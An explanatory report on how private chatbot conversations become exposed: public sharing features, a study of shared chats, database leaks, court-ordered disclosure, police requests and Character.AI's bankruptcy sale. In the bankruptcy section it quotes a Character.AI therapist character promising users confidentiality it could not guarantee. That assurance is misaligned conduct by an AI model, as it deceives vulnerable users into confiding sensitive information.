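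OpenAI withdrew the option within days. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, as saying that the option created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things". Users had to tick a box to turn it on, but OpenAI decided that this did not prevent enough accidents.

Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had less choice because xAI automatically published shared links on Grok's website and left them open to search engines. Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats by August 2025. The chats included medical and psychological questions and at least one password. Even someone who used the button to email a chat to themselves could have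 made it public. Two users Forbes contacted had not known their chats were online. xAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment.

Meta AI's app had a public feed called Discover, where users could post their conversations. Thurrott reported that when the app launched in April 2025, Meta promised that "nothing is shared to your feed unless you choose to post it". People still posted medical and tax records, home addresses and confessions of affairs. One person added "keep this private" to posts that were already public, according to Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'*.

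Security expert Rachel Tobac argued that people don't expect a chatbot to have a social media feed because other chatbots don't have one. Mozilla, which campaigns for online privacy, criticised the app for lacking the familiar signs that a post will be public. In June, Meta added a warning to the button, although it seemed to appear only the first time someone posted. Meta also pointed out that posting took several steps, but extra steps help only if at least one of them makes clear who will see the post.

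The designs of Grok and Meta AI seem misleading, whatever their makers intended. ChatGPT's checkbox was closer to a real choice, though its design made it easy to choose wrongly. Claude falls somewhere between them, because "anyone with the link" was accurate but gave users little reason to think their chats might appear on Google.

### What 100,000 shared chats contained

In *Chatbot Confessions* (*Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues examined what people had revealed in shared chatbot conversations. In August 2025, they searched web archives and search engine indexes for links to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot chats that users had shared. They found 123,961 links, retrieved 102,627 conversations and analysed 100,342. ChatGPT accounted for 87% of them.

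The team removed the chatbots' replies and replaced details such as email addresses and phone numbers with codes. A language model running on the team's own computer then searched the users' messages for 44 types of private information. It found some in 8,131 conversations, or 8%. These were the main categories:

| Private information | Times found |
|---|---|
| Locations, mostly addresses | 3,485 |
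| Names, jobs, family and similar facts | 2,217 |
| Official ID numbers and account IDs | 1,030 |
| Contact details | 829 |
| Financial details | 447 |
| Health | 327 |
| Passwords and access keys | 250 |

The model made many mistakes. Its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three privacy experts on 77.5% of 200 sampled conversations. It reported locations about twice as often as the experts did, partly because it counted general mentions of cities. It also missed many names, jobs and similar facts, so these may actually be more common than locations.

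The overall figure of 8% is probably too low, because the experts found private information in 31 of the 117 sampled conversations that the model had labeled as having none. If those 117 were typical, about 31% of the whole collection would contain private information. This estimate is rough because the team chose the sample to include conversations with and without private information and may have balanced it in other ways.

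The categories would cover the diary entry's panic attack and Dana's name. But the researchers left out religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, because people usually reveal these indirectly and they are hard to judge consistently. The study therefore can't show how often shared chats exposed some of the facts that European law protects most strictly.

About 2,000 conversations were long enough to split into parts. The model found private information in 20% of these, as longer chats give people more chances to reveal something. In the conversations with private information, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people may relax as they go on, but acknowledge that some tasks require the details late. Either way, someone who checks only the beginning of a long chat before sharing it could miss most of what it reveals.

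### Studying chats without their writers' consent

None of the users had agreed to take part in the study. Mollaeefar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that the public outcry suggested many people had not understood what sharing meant. The researchers treated the conversations as confidential even though anyone could have read them.

The researchers kept the text on their own machines and read only the 200 conversations they needed to check the model. They report totals, withhold some details of how they found the links, and plan to delete the collection after publication. They also confirmed that outsiders could no longer find the links the same way.

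These precautions protect the writers but make the results harder to check, because nobody else can reanalyse the conversations. They don't fully answer the objection from contextual integrity, since a person who meant to show a chat to one friend did not choose to let researchers read it. The study's justification is that it could lead companies to warn people before they share, and this is easier to accept because the team made limited use of the text.

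### What shared chats leave unknown

Mollaeefar and colleagues call their figures a lower bound for AI conversations in general, arguing that people share chats they consider suitable for others and keep the most private ones to themselves. That is plausible for confessions, but the study had no unshared chats for comparison. People may share a chat to pass on work or show someone a useful answer, and such chats could contain more addresses and account numbers than usual and fewer secrets.

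The collection also includes only links that a search engine or archive had found. Someone who posts a link on a public forum may care less about privacy than someone who sends it to one friend. Readers can't tell from the text whether a particular person meant to publish the conversation. The study shows that real people's private details became public, but not how many people shared by mistake or how often people confide in chatbots.

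### Databases left open

A security failure can expose chats that nobody shared. In January 2026, 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* described such a failure at Chat & Ask AI, an app that claims more than 50 million users. An independent researcher who goes by Harry gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Some users had asked how to kill themselves painlessly, and others had asked the app to write suicide notes.

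The app stored its data with Firebase, a Google service for app developers. A configuration mistake made it easy for outsiders to register as "authenticated" users and reach that data. The files contained users' entire chat histories, as Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reported, and some data from the developer's other apps. The Turkish developer, Codeway, fixed the problem within hours of hearing about it, according to The CyberWire.

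Chat & Ask AI is a "wrapper", an app that passes users' messages to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Codeway, the app's developer, also kept the chat history, and its database exposed the conversations. Someone who picked Claude in the app was therefore relying on Codeway's security as well as Anthropic's.

The other exposure involved Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two AI companion apps. On 28 August 2025, Cybernews researchers found that the apps' Hong Kong developer, Imagime Interactive, had left a server unprotected. The server ran Kafka, software that moves data between parts of a system, and was carrying private conversations as they happened, along with links to users' photos. The exposure affected more than 400,000 people, according to Teiss' *AI girlfriend apps expose millions of private chats and images*. Fox News reported that it included over 43 million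 messages and 600,000 images and videos.

heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* reported that the server stayed open until mid-September and also revealed how much money some users had spent. Both apps are no longer in the app stores. Security researchers discovered both exposures, which does not prove that criminals copied the data, but someone else may have found it first.

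## Court orders and police requests for chatbot conversations

A court can order a provider to hand over its users' chats or forbid it from deleting them. Judges in New York have issued both kinds of order to OpenAI in a copyright case unrelated to what most of those users wrote about.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that OpenAI had copied millions of Times articles to build ChatGPT. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, the part of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The Times and several other publishers, who file together as the News Plaintiffs, also say that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its replies. If it does, users' conversations would contain the evidence.

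### The order to keep deleted chats

A company facing a lawsuit normally has to stop destroying possible evidence. OpenAI kept deleting chats when users asked it to, so in January 2025 the publishers suing it asked the court to intervene. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be ...". The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

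According to a second order issued three days later, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), OpenAI replied that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the few it deleted could hardly change the case. But the remaining chats may not be typical. For example, people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles might delete those chats more often than others. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, an account by the law firm Duane Morris, gives this kind of bias as one of the judge's reasons.

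OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), explained in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* that the order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans. It also covered most businesses that send text to OpenAI's models through their own software. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu plans, and businesses whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing their text. Someone keeping a diary on a personal account therefore had less protection than an employee of a large company.

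OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The company said then that it would keep storing some data from April to September 2025 in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

If an American deleted a diary entry from ChatGPT in June 2025, OpenAI may still have a copy, or it may have deleted the entry despite a court order to keep deleted chats. The News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting many chats in this way. In February 2026, Judge Wang called OpenAI's compliance "an ongoing issue".

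### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The sampled chats came from personal accounts and dated from December 2022 to November 2024.

In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats connected with the publishers' articles. The publishers said OpenAI had agreed to hand over all 20 million. Judge Wang sided with the publishers in November, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported.

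In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) cited the publishers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats were likely to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 conversations out of 20 million. Judge Wang took a broader view of relevance. National Law Review explains that chats containing no news articles can still bear on OpenAI's defence, because fair use depends partly on how people use the copied material. For instance, OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT doesn't replace a newspaper because most people use it for recipes and diaries, and the publishers would want to check that claim.

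That is a good reason to look at some unrelated chats, but a weaker one for handing over 20 million. A few thousand random conversations would give a fair picture of ordinary use, and OpenAI could have searched the whole sample for copied articles. But the publishers would have had to trust searches run by their opponent, which they now accuse of misleading the court about its ability to search chats.

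OpenAI described the order as one of the largest transfers of personal information that a federal district court had ever required. Its examples of what people write in ChatGPT included intimate letters and questions about their immigration status. The publishers called this privacy concern "simply a pretext" in a letter to Judge Wang, News Plaintiffs' *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). They had asked only for chats without identifying details, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that the Times could not make the chats public outside the court process.

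In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a privacy specialist at the University of Vermont, argued that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data. The criticism is only partly fair, since many users want to keep their old chats, but a court can't order a company to produce text it never stored.

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or about a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January.

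In March, she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The same order required OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal. Courts could demand diaries long before chatbots existed, but usually only from the writer or someone close to the writer. A chatbot provider can hand over the text of people who have no part in the case and may never hear about it.

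In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI by barring it from relying on the 20 million chats and by treating it as established that ChatGPT reproduced their work on a large scale. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history", MLex reported in August (*OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). On 2 November, both sides were still waiting for the court to decide whether it could settle the fair use question without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

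### What is left after the names are gone

OpenAI says it ran the chats through software that removes identifying details and other sensitive items, such as passwords. If the entry about Dana were in the sample, the software should have removed the names. A reader would still learn that a woman was about to leave her partner, that she had sworn a friend to secrecy, and that the friend had had two panic attacks in a month.

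OpenAI cited the legal scholar Paul Ohm's 2010 article on the "surprising failure of anonymization", and language models have since made it easier to search for the author of an unsigned text. The dispute over redactions shows that stricter editing is not an easy solution, because lawyers who want to know how people use ChatGPT need to see what the conversations are about, and a diary's subject matter is private.

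How much of one person's life the sample contains depends on how they used ChatGPT. National Law Review puts the sample at 0.5% of OpenAI's logs. At that rate, someone who started a new chat for every daily entry in 2023 would have about an 84% chance of having at least one in the sample, though probably only one or two. Someone who wrote the whole year's entries in a single chat would have just a 0.5% chance, but the lawyers would receive the entire diary. (If OpenAI had 20 billion conversations to draw from, the first figure would fall to about 31%.)

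The limits on access probably protect users more than the redactions do. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and their technical consultants may read the chats. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop them from copying or printing irrelevant chats. These limits depend on people obeying the rules and keeping the material secure.

### How police obtain chats

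American police usually need a warrant to get a particular person's chats. A judge grants one if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. A subpoena is easier to get because police do not have to persuade a judge of this first. OpenAI's policy for government agencies (OpenAI, 2026) requires only a subpoena for account information, such as a name, email address or payment record, but a warrant or its equivalent for the text of conversations.

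The request has to identify the account and the period it covers. Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. OpenAI promises to tell the user before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency when a warning could endanger someone.

OpenAI may give user data to police without a warrant in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury. The police must explain why they don't have time to get one and how the data would help. The person in danger could be the user, so this exception might apply to someone who had written about suicide.

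Users in the EEA and Switzerland deal with OpenAI's Irish company. To get their data, Irish police need an order authorised by a judge, and foreign police generally have to go through official channels between governments.

Requests have risen quickly. OpenAI received 13 demands for the content of chats and files in the second half of 2024. For the same months of 2025, OpenAI reported 75, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026:

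| Requests received | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account information | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests for user content, but only one of ten emergency requests. The content came from 84 accounts, or roughly one for every ten million of ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered about 800 million at the time. Anthropic received two requests for user content in those six months, covering eight accounts, and complied with both.

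These totals leave out most national security demands, which US law allows companies to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for late 2025. The totals also leave out chats that police find on someone's phone or computer, which is how the FBI obtained the conversations in the best-documented criminal case.

Private litigants, such as the other side in a divorce, can also try to get chats. OpenAI (2026) has a separate procedure for requests from private litigants and says it will notify the user first where legally possible and appropriate.

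### Why a chatbot isn't a lawyer or a doctor

In the criminal case, prosecutors charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was under investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents then searched his home and took about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Heppner's lawyers argued that the government had no right to read them.

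In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, the defense relied first on attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled in February that the documents failed at least two parts of this test: Claude is not a lawyer, and the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.

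The purpose of the chats was harder to decide. Heppner said he had used Claude to prepare for talking to his lawyers, and he later gave them the results. But they had not told him to use it. Rakoff suggested that the answer might have been different if they had, because Claude might then have counted as something like a lawyer's assistant.

In a ruling that helped prosecutors in a fraud case, Rakoff also cited Stein's decision on the 20 million chats, made no more than six weeks earlier in a dispute over newspaper articles. Stein had found that users' privacy interests were limited because they gave their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business.

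Heppner also argued that the documents were protected as work product, which is material prepared for a legal case. Rakoff held that this protection did not cover documents Heppner had produced on his own initiative. Another judge in the same district had protected material that a woman prepared for litigation without a lawyer's direction in *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a case that did not involve AI. Rakoff disagreed with that decision and was not bound by it.

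AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists a contrary ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, which protected work product made with AI's help. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) warns against reading too much into Rakoff's decision, which applied old rules to one set of facts and did not establish that using AI always destroys privilege.

Neither view of work product would help most diarists, because a journal about panic attacks isn't written to prepare for a lawsuit. They would be more likely to compare ChatGPT with a therapist. Heppner's case did not involve therapy, but Rakoff noted that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship", for example with a licensed professional who has duties to the client and can face discipline. A chatbot is not a licensed professional, so by that reasoning a court would probably treat a confession to ChatGPT much like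 an unprotected letter to an acquaintance.

Rakoff also held that Heppner gave up any privilege in information from his lawyers when he shared it with Claude. Someone who tells a chatbot what they discussed with their therapist might face the same argument. A court could treat medical confidences differently, but it would be safer not to depend on that.

### When the provider contacts the police

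Providers also report users without waiting for a request, as OpenAI does when its staff find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A journal entry about hating a boss should not meet that threshold, but one that named the boss, a weapon and a day might.

Most of the reports OpenAI is known to make concern children. When OpenAI finds sexual abuse material or other signs that a child is in danger, it reports this to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US organisation that passes reports on to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received for user data. The comparison is rough because OpenAI can send several reports about one user or image. The same transparency page gives no figure for reports about threats of violence.

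The case for reporting threats is strong when the danger is real. A person planning an attack may tell only the chatbot, and OpenAI's staff could be the only people able to prevent it. Therapists' duty of confidentiality also has exceptions for serious threats, so a chatbot company that never reported anyone would keep stricter confidentiality than therapists do.

The objection is that people who fear being reported will stop asking for help. Some people have unwanted violent thoughts that horrify them and that they would never act on. They have good reason to talk to someone, but also to worry about how a stranger would read what they wrote. A therapist can ask what a patient meant and get to know them over months, but a reviewer at OpenAI has only the text, which might be a joke or part of a novel.

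OpenAI has made a similar argument against the publishers. Its appeal quotes an opinion that disclosing chats "will destroy the candid relationship that makes A.I. useful for mental health". Handing over 20 million conversations is very different from reporting one credible threat, but a frightened user may not see the difference, particularly if they don't know the threshold for reporting.

It is hard to tell how many people this deters, because those who decide not to write leave no record. OpenAI could make the benefit of reporting easier to judge by publishing how many threats it reports and how often the police find a real danger. It could also explain its reporting threshold within ChatGPT before people confide in it, as many therapists do at a first appointment.

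## The sale of Character.AI and its users' chats

A court can also decide who gets a provider's stored chats when the provider goes bankrupt. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, is asking a US bankruptcy court in Delaware to approve the sale of its business, including its users' conversations. As of 5 December 2026, the court had not ruled.

Character.AI users create characters and publish them for others to talk to. Many are fictional, but some pose as therapists or doctors, and people have told them about their mental health and relationships. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a therapist character's reply to two consumer groups that tested it: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The language model that generated this reply had no control over what the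 company did with its database.

### From the bankruptcy filing to the auction

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October, which means it will deal with its debts under a court's supervision and may sell what it owns. In January, it had settled five lawsuits alleging that its chatbot contributed to teenagers' suicides, according to Novara Media's *Chatbot Firm Linked to Teen Suicide Wants to Sell Private Chats* (2026).

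The company divided its property into two parts. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property, excluding the app, the brand and users' chats. Other bidders could compete for the rest, including the app and the chats.

On 27 October, the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman would independently advise the judge on how the sale would affect customers' privacy and how to limit the damage. The attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C., backed the request two days later. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge, Brendan Shannon, did not require an ombudsman but "strongly encourage[d]" the company to consider one, according to anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The company had argued that its privacy policy made one unnecessary,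 though it was also negotiating with the Trustee. By 18 November, the court had ordered the appointment and the Trustee had chosen Lucy Thompson, a data privacy expert, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a bidder for the chats, was formed in Delaware on 13 November. The next day, Character Technologies named it the "stalking horse", the bidder whose offer starts the auction. It offered $10 million.

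On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and Washington, D.C., objected to the terms, partly because nobody knew who was behind the bidder. The company had tried to keep this secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to the bidder's role in the auction, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, though this did not mean they endorsed the sale.

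The company announced on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month if the judge approves.

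### What the buyer would receive

The states' objection covers the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. Each chat is tied to the user's profile, IP address and possibly other location data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). The data also includes Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged. If those scores reflect signs of self-harm, whoever holds them could find some of the most vulnerable users without reading their chats.

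The 21 million figure seems to come from the company's own records. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) traces it to a complaint by Kentucky, which cited 21.6 million US accounts. The service has fewer active users, which the US Trustee put at 12 million a month worldwide. But an abandoned account can still contain years of chats, and its owner is less likely to hear about the sale.

About 2.1 million of the US accounts are registered to minors. Under the terms announced on 2 December, the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or the data associated with them. By the states' figures, that leaves about 19 million US accounts that would transfer.

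How well this protects children depends on how the company identifies them. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 could still be among the 19 million. So could someone who confided in a character at 16 and has since turned 18, because the announcement refers to under-18 users' accounts, not to everything people wrote before turning 18.

The buyer would also get Character.AI's models. The company lets users in the UK and the EU opt out of having their data used for training, which suggests that it has trained models on other users' chats. Deleting an account before the sale would remove the user's conversations, but probably not their influence on any model already trained on them.

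### The bankruptcy rule on personal data

Since 2005, US bankruptcy law has restricted the sale of customers' personal information. The restriction applies if a company gave its customers a privacy policy that prohibited passing such information to unaffiliated parties, and the policy was in force on the day the company filed for bankruptcy. The company may then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it after an ombudsman has been appointed. Before approving a sale, the court must consider its circumstances and find that nobody has shown it would break other laws.

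The rule therefore holds companies to their own promises but sets no minimum standard of privacy, so it does not restrict a company that reserved the right to transfer its customers' data.

Which promises count also matters. The fullest recent discussion is in *23andMe Holding Co* (2025), a decision by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri on the sale of a DNA-testing company. Neil Richards, the law professor who served as ombudsman, argued that the applicable policy could differ between customers, depending on the terms in force when each signed up. He also wanted to count promises on 23andMe's blogs and elsewhere on its website. The judge disagreed and counted only the formal privacy policy in force on the filing date, partly because a court has to decide quickly whether it needs an ombudsman.

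This reading lets a company loosen its privacy policy shortly before it files for bankruptcy, which the legal scholar Christopher Bradley calls "an invitation for mischief". The judge accepted that description but thought the mischief had limits, and rejected 23andMe's argument that a permissive policy freed it from state laws on transferring personal data. A company with a loose policy may avoid having an ombudsman appointed, but the sale must still be legal.

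According to the Trustee's filing, described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), Character Technologies updated its policy on 1 July 2026 while it was "actively seeking to sell its assets". The Trustee called the policy ambiguous and asked the company to document earlier versions and how it told users about changes.

The July update may have made little difference, because anoni.net found that a version of the policy from August 2025 already allowed the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets. But the company also told users in its policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", and the states argue that the auction contradicts this.

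The two statements are compatible if the first is about selling the whole business and the second is about trading in data. Early versions of 23andMe's policy contained a similar pair of statements, and the judge held that even those versions would have allowed the sale. A Delaware judge doesn't have to follow that Missouri decision, but Character Technologies seems to have the better argument on the bankruptcy rule itself. By the same reasoning, the therapist character's promise would not count, because it was never part of the formal policy. The states could still argue that the promise was deceptive under their consumer protection laws.

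Few users would read the policy as closely as a bankruptcy lawyer, so someone who saw "we do not sell" and heard the same from a character had good reason to think their chats would stay with the company. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that, at the very least, customers should have to opt into the transfer of their data.

### The states' objections and the company's reply

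The states' strongest evidence is the contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November, which Rijo (2026) examines in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The contract requires a court order that moves the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties" and protects the buyer from claims over past conversations. The company's promises about user consent and age checks lapse when the sale closes, and the buyer made no commitments on privacy or safety after that.

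The states conclude that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and that it could sell the data or pass it to a related company without telling users. According to *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America warned the court that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats.

Saubestre was more optimistic about the old policy. In October, before the contract existed, she said the policy would bind a buyer unless users agreed to a change, though some might agree in return for incentives. The contract makes that less certain because it also requires that the court's order impose no obligations the buyer hasn't accepted. If the judge adds strict conditions anyway, the buyer might have grounds to withdraw.

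The states also question how independent the buyer is. The only employee it would have to hire is Character.AI's top lawyer, although the company told the court that the two have no ties. The states asked the court to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. They also asked it to reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, but it did not.

Character Technologies replies that "this transaction is not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says Smirks and Pangs will keep running the platform, and that the data has to move with it so people can still reach their accounts, characters and chat histories. It adds that the buyer is committed to the safety and privacy standards Character.AI has upheld.

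A company that runs the service needs people to keep confiding in it, while a data broker could sell the chats once and never deal with the users again. Many users would be upset to lose their characters, and the platform would have shut down without a buyer willing to run it. Under contextual integrity, the information would still serve the purpose people shared it for, but it would have a new recipient.

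But the reply describes the buyer's plans, which can change, particularly at a service that has already gone bankrupt once. The states are worried about what the buyer would be allowed to do. Alaska's acting attorney general raised a similar worry, that a new owner could reverse Character.AI's voluntary limits on minors, as Alaska Native News reported in *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). If Smirks and Pangs intends to keep the existing standards, it would lose little by accepting them as conditions of the sale.

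The company has met some of the states' demands by naming the backer and excluding under-18s' accounts from the sale. Its announcement mentions no limit on what the buyer may do with adults' chats, including those with therapist characters.

Jones wants the court to go further and pause the sale until it determines whether the company had a legal right to collect the data and build its models from it. But the company told the court that it could not fund a much longer process, and if it ran out of cash, there might be no business left to sell.

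### How 23andMe's sale differed

23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025 and had about 13 million customers by the time of the sale hearing in June. The buyer was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit run by 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, Anne Wojcicki. Its terms were much more protective than the ones Smirks and Pangs signed in November:

| | 23andMe, 2025 | Character.AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
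| Price | $305 million | Over $32 million |
| Buyer | Non-profit run by the co-founder | New company with an investment firm behind it |
| Privacy policy after the sale | The same, with added safeguards | No commitment in the contract |
| Right to delete data | Kept permanently | No duty to honour requests, according to the states |
| Later sales of the data | Limited | No limits, according to the states |

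(The last three entries for Character.AI describe the November terms, which the parties may have changed since.)

More than 30 states initially objected to the 23andMe sale, but many dropped their opposition. Seventeen states and Washington, D.C., argued that TTAM was not really a third party because Wojcicki ran it, according to Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025). That argument would be hard to make about a company formed the day before it was selected.

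The states that kept fighting 23andMe (California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah) also had laws that generally require a genetic-testing company to get a customer's express consent before transferring their genetic data. Against Character.AI, the attorneys general have mainly cited broader laws on deceptive business practices and a federal law on the data of children under 13.

Richards had recommended that 23andMe get each customer's consent before the transfer. Failing that, he suggested letting TTAM hold the data but not use it until the customer agreed. The judge thought either requirement would backfire. TTAM could instead have taken over 23andMe itself through a reorganisation. The data would then never have left the company, so the consent laws would not have applied. A reorganisation would have cost about $20 million more, and customers would have lost the added safeguards.

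Any rule about selling data has a gap, because the company that holds the data can itself be sold. If a new owner buys a company that holds someone's diary, the diary legally stays with the same company, but different people now decide what happens to it. The person who wrote it would presumably care about both kinds of sale.

The judge approved the deal in June 2025 while conceding that there was "nothing a court can do to ensure that customer data will be protected" afterwards. TTAM would still have to obey the law, and customers could delete their accounts, as about 1.9 million had done since the bankruptcy began.

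Character.AI's users can also delete their accounts or export their data. Doing so before the sale closes would be safer, since the November contract did not oblige the buyer to honour later requests. This only helps people who know about the sale and can still log in. If the diarist had told a therapist character about Dana, it would not help Dana, who would have no account to delete.

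## Rules on storing, reviewing and training on private conversations

Character Technologies changed its privacy policy a few months before it went bankrupt, and many of its users probably never noticed. Anthropic made a bigger change to its terms in August 2025, but it asked every Claude user about it on screen.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on people's chats unless they opted in, reported a chat to the company or wrote something its safety systems flagged. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that people on the Free, Pro and Max plans would have to choose whether to let the company train on their chats. Anthropic said the chats would help it improve future models and make its safety systems less likely to flag harmless conversations.

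*Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025) describes the pop-up shown to existing users. It had a large heading about updated terms and a big black "Accept" button, with a switch for training below in smaller print, already set to "On". Users could press "Not now" until the deadline, which Anthropic moved from 28 September to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

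Anthropic called this a choice, and every user had to answer, but anyone who pressed the large button without reading the small print agreed to training. The choice was still more visible than ChatGPT's switch, which users have to find under "Data controls" in their settings, according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*.

The new terms covered new chats and any old chat that a user resumed. If someone started a journal in a single chat in 2024 and added an entry in November 2025 with the switch on, the whole chat presumably became available for training.

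### Five years or 30 days

Anthropic tied retention to the same switch. It announced that it would keep data for five years if a user allowed training, and would otherwise continue with its "existing 30-day data retention period". According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the 30 days start when the user deletes a chat, so a journal stays in its writer's history until they delete it, even if they refused training. The five years apply to a copy in Anthropic's training systems.

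| Situation | How long Anthropic may keep the text |
|---|---|
| Saved chat, training off | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| Saved chat, training on | The same, plus a de-identified training copy for up to 5 years |
| Incognito chat | 30 days |
| Chat rated with a thumbs up or down | 5 years |
| Chat flagged as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years |

(Anthropic may keep any of these for longer if the law requires it, to resolve disputes or to combat violations of its rules.)

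If someone who has opted out of training rates a reply, Anthropic can still keep a copy of the conversation for five years. When safety software flags a chat, Anthropic also keeps the software's scores for up to seven years, so the record of the flag can remain for five years after the writing itself is deleted.

Anthropic will not use a chat in future training if the user later deletes it or turns training off. But the company can't remove the chat from a model it has already trained, and it won't remove the chat from a training run in progress.

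### Two comparisons of company policies

Anthropic's change brought it into line with its competitors. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what six American companies told users about their chats. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed the links, and opened new accounts to find other documents users would see. They found 28 documents, including at least six for OpenAI. They sorted the contents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy law, and a second person reviewed each person's work.

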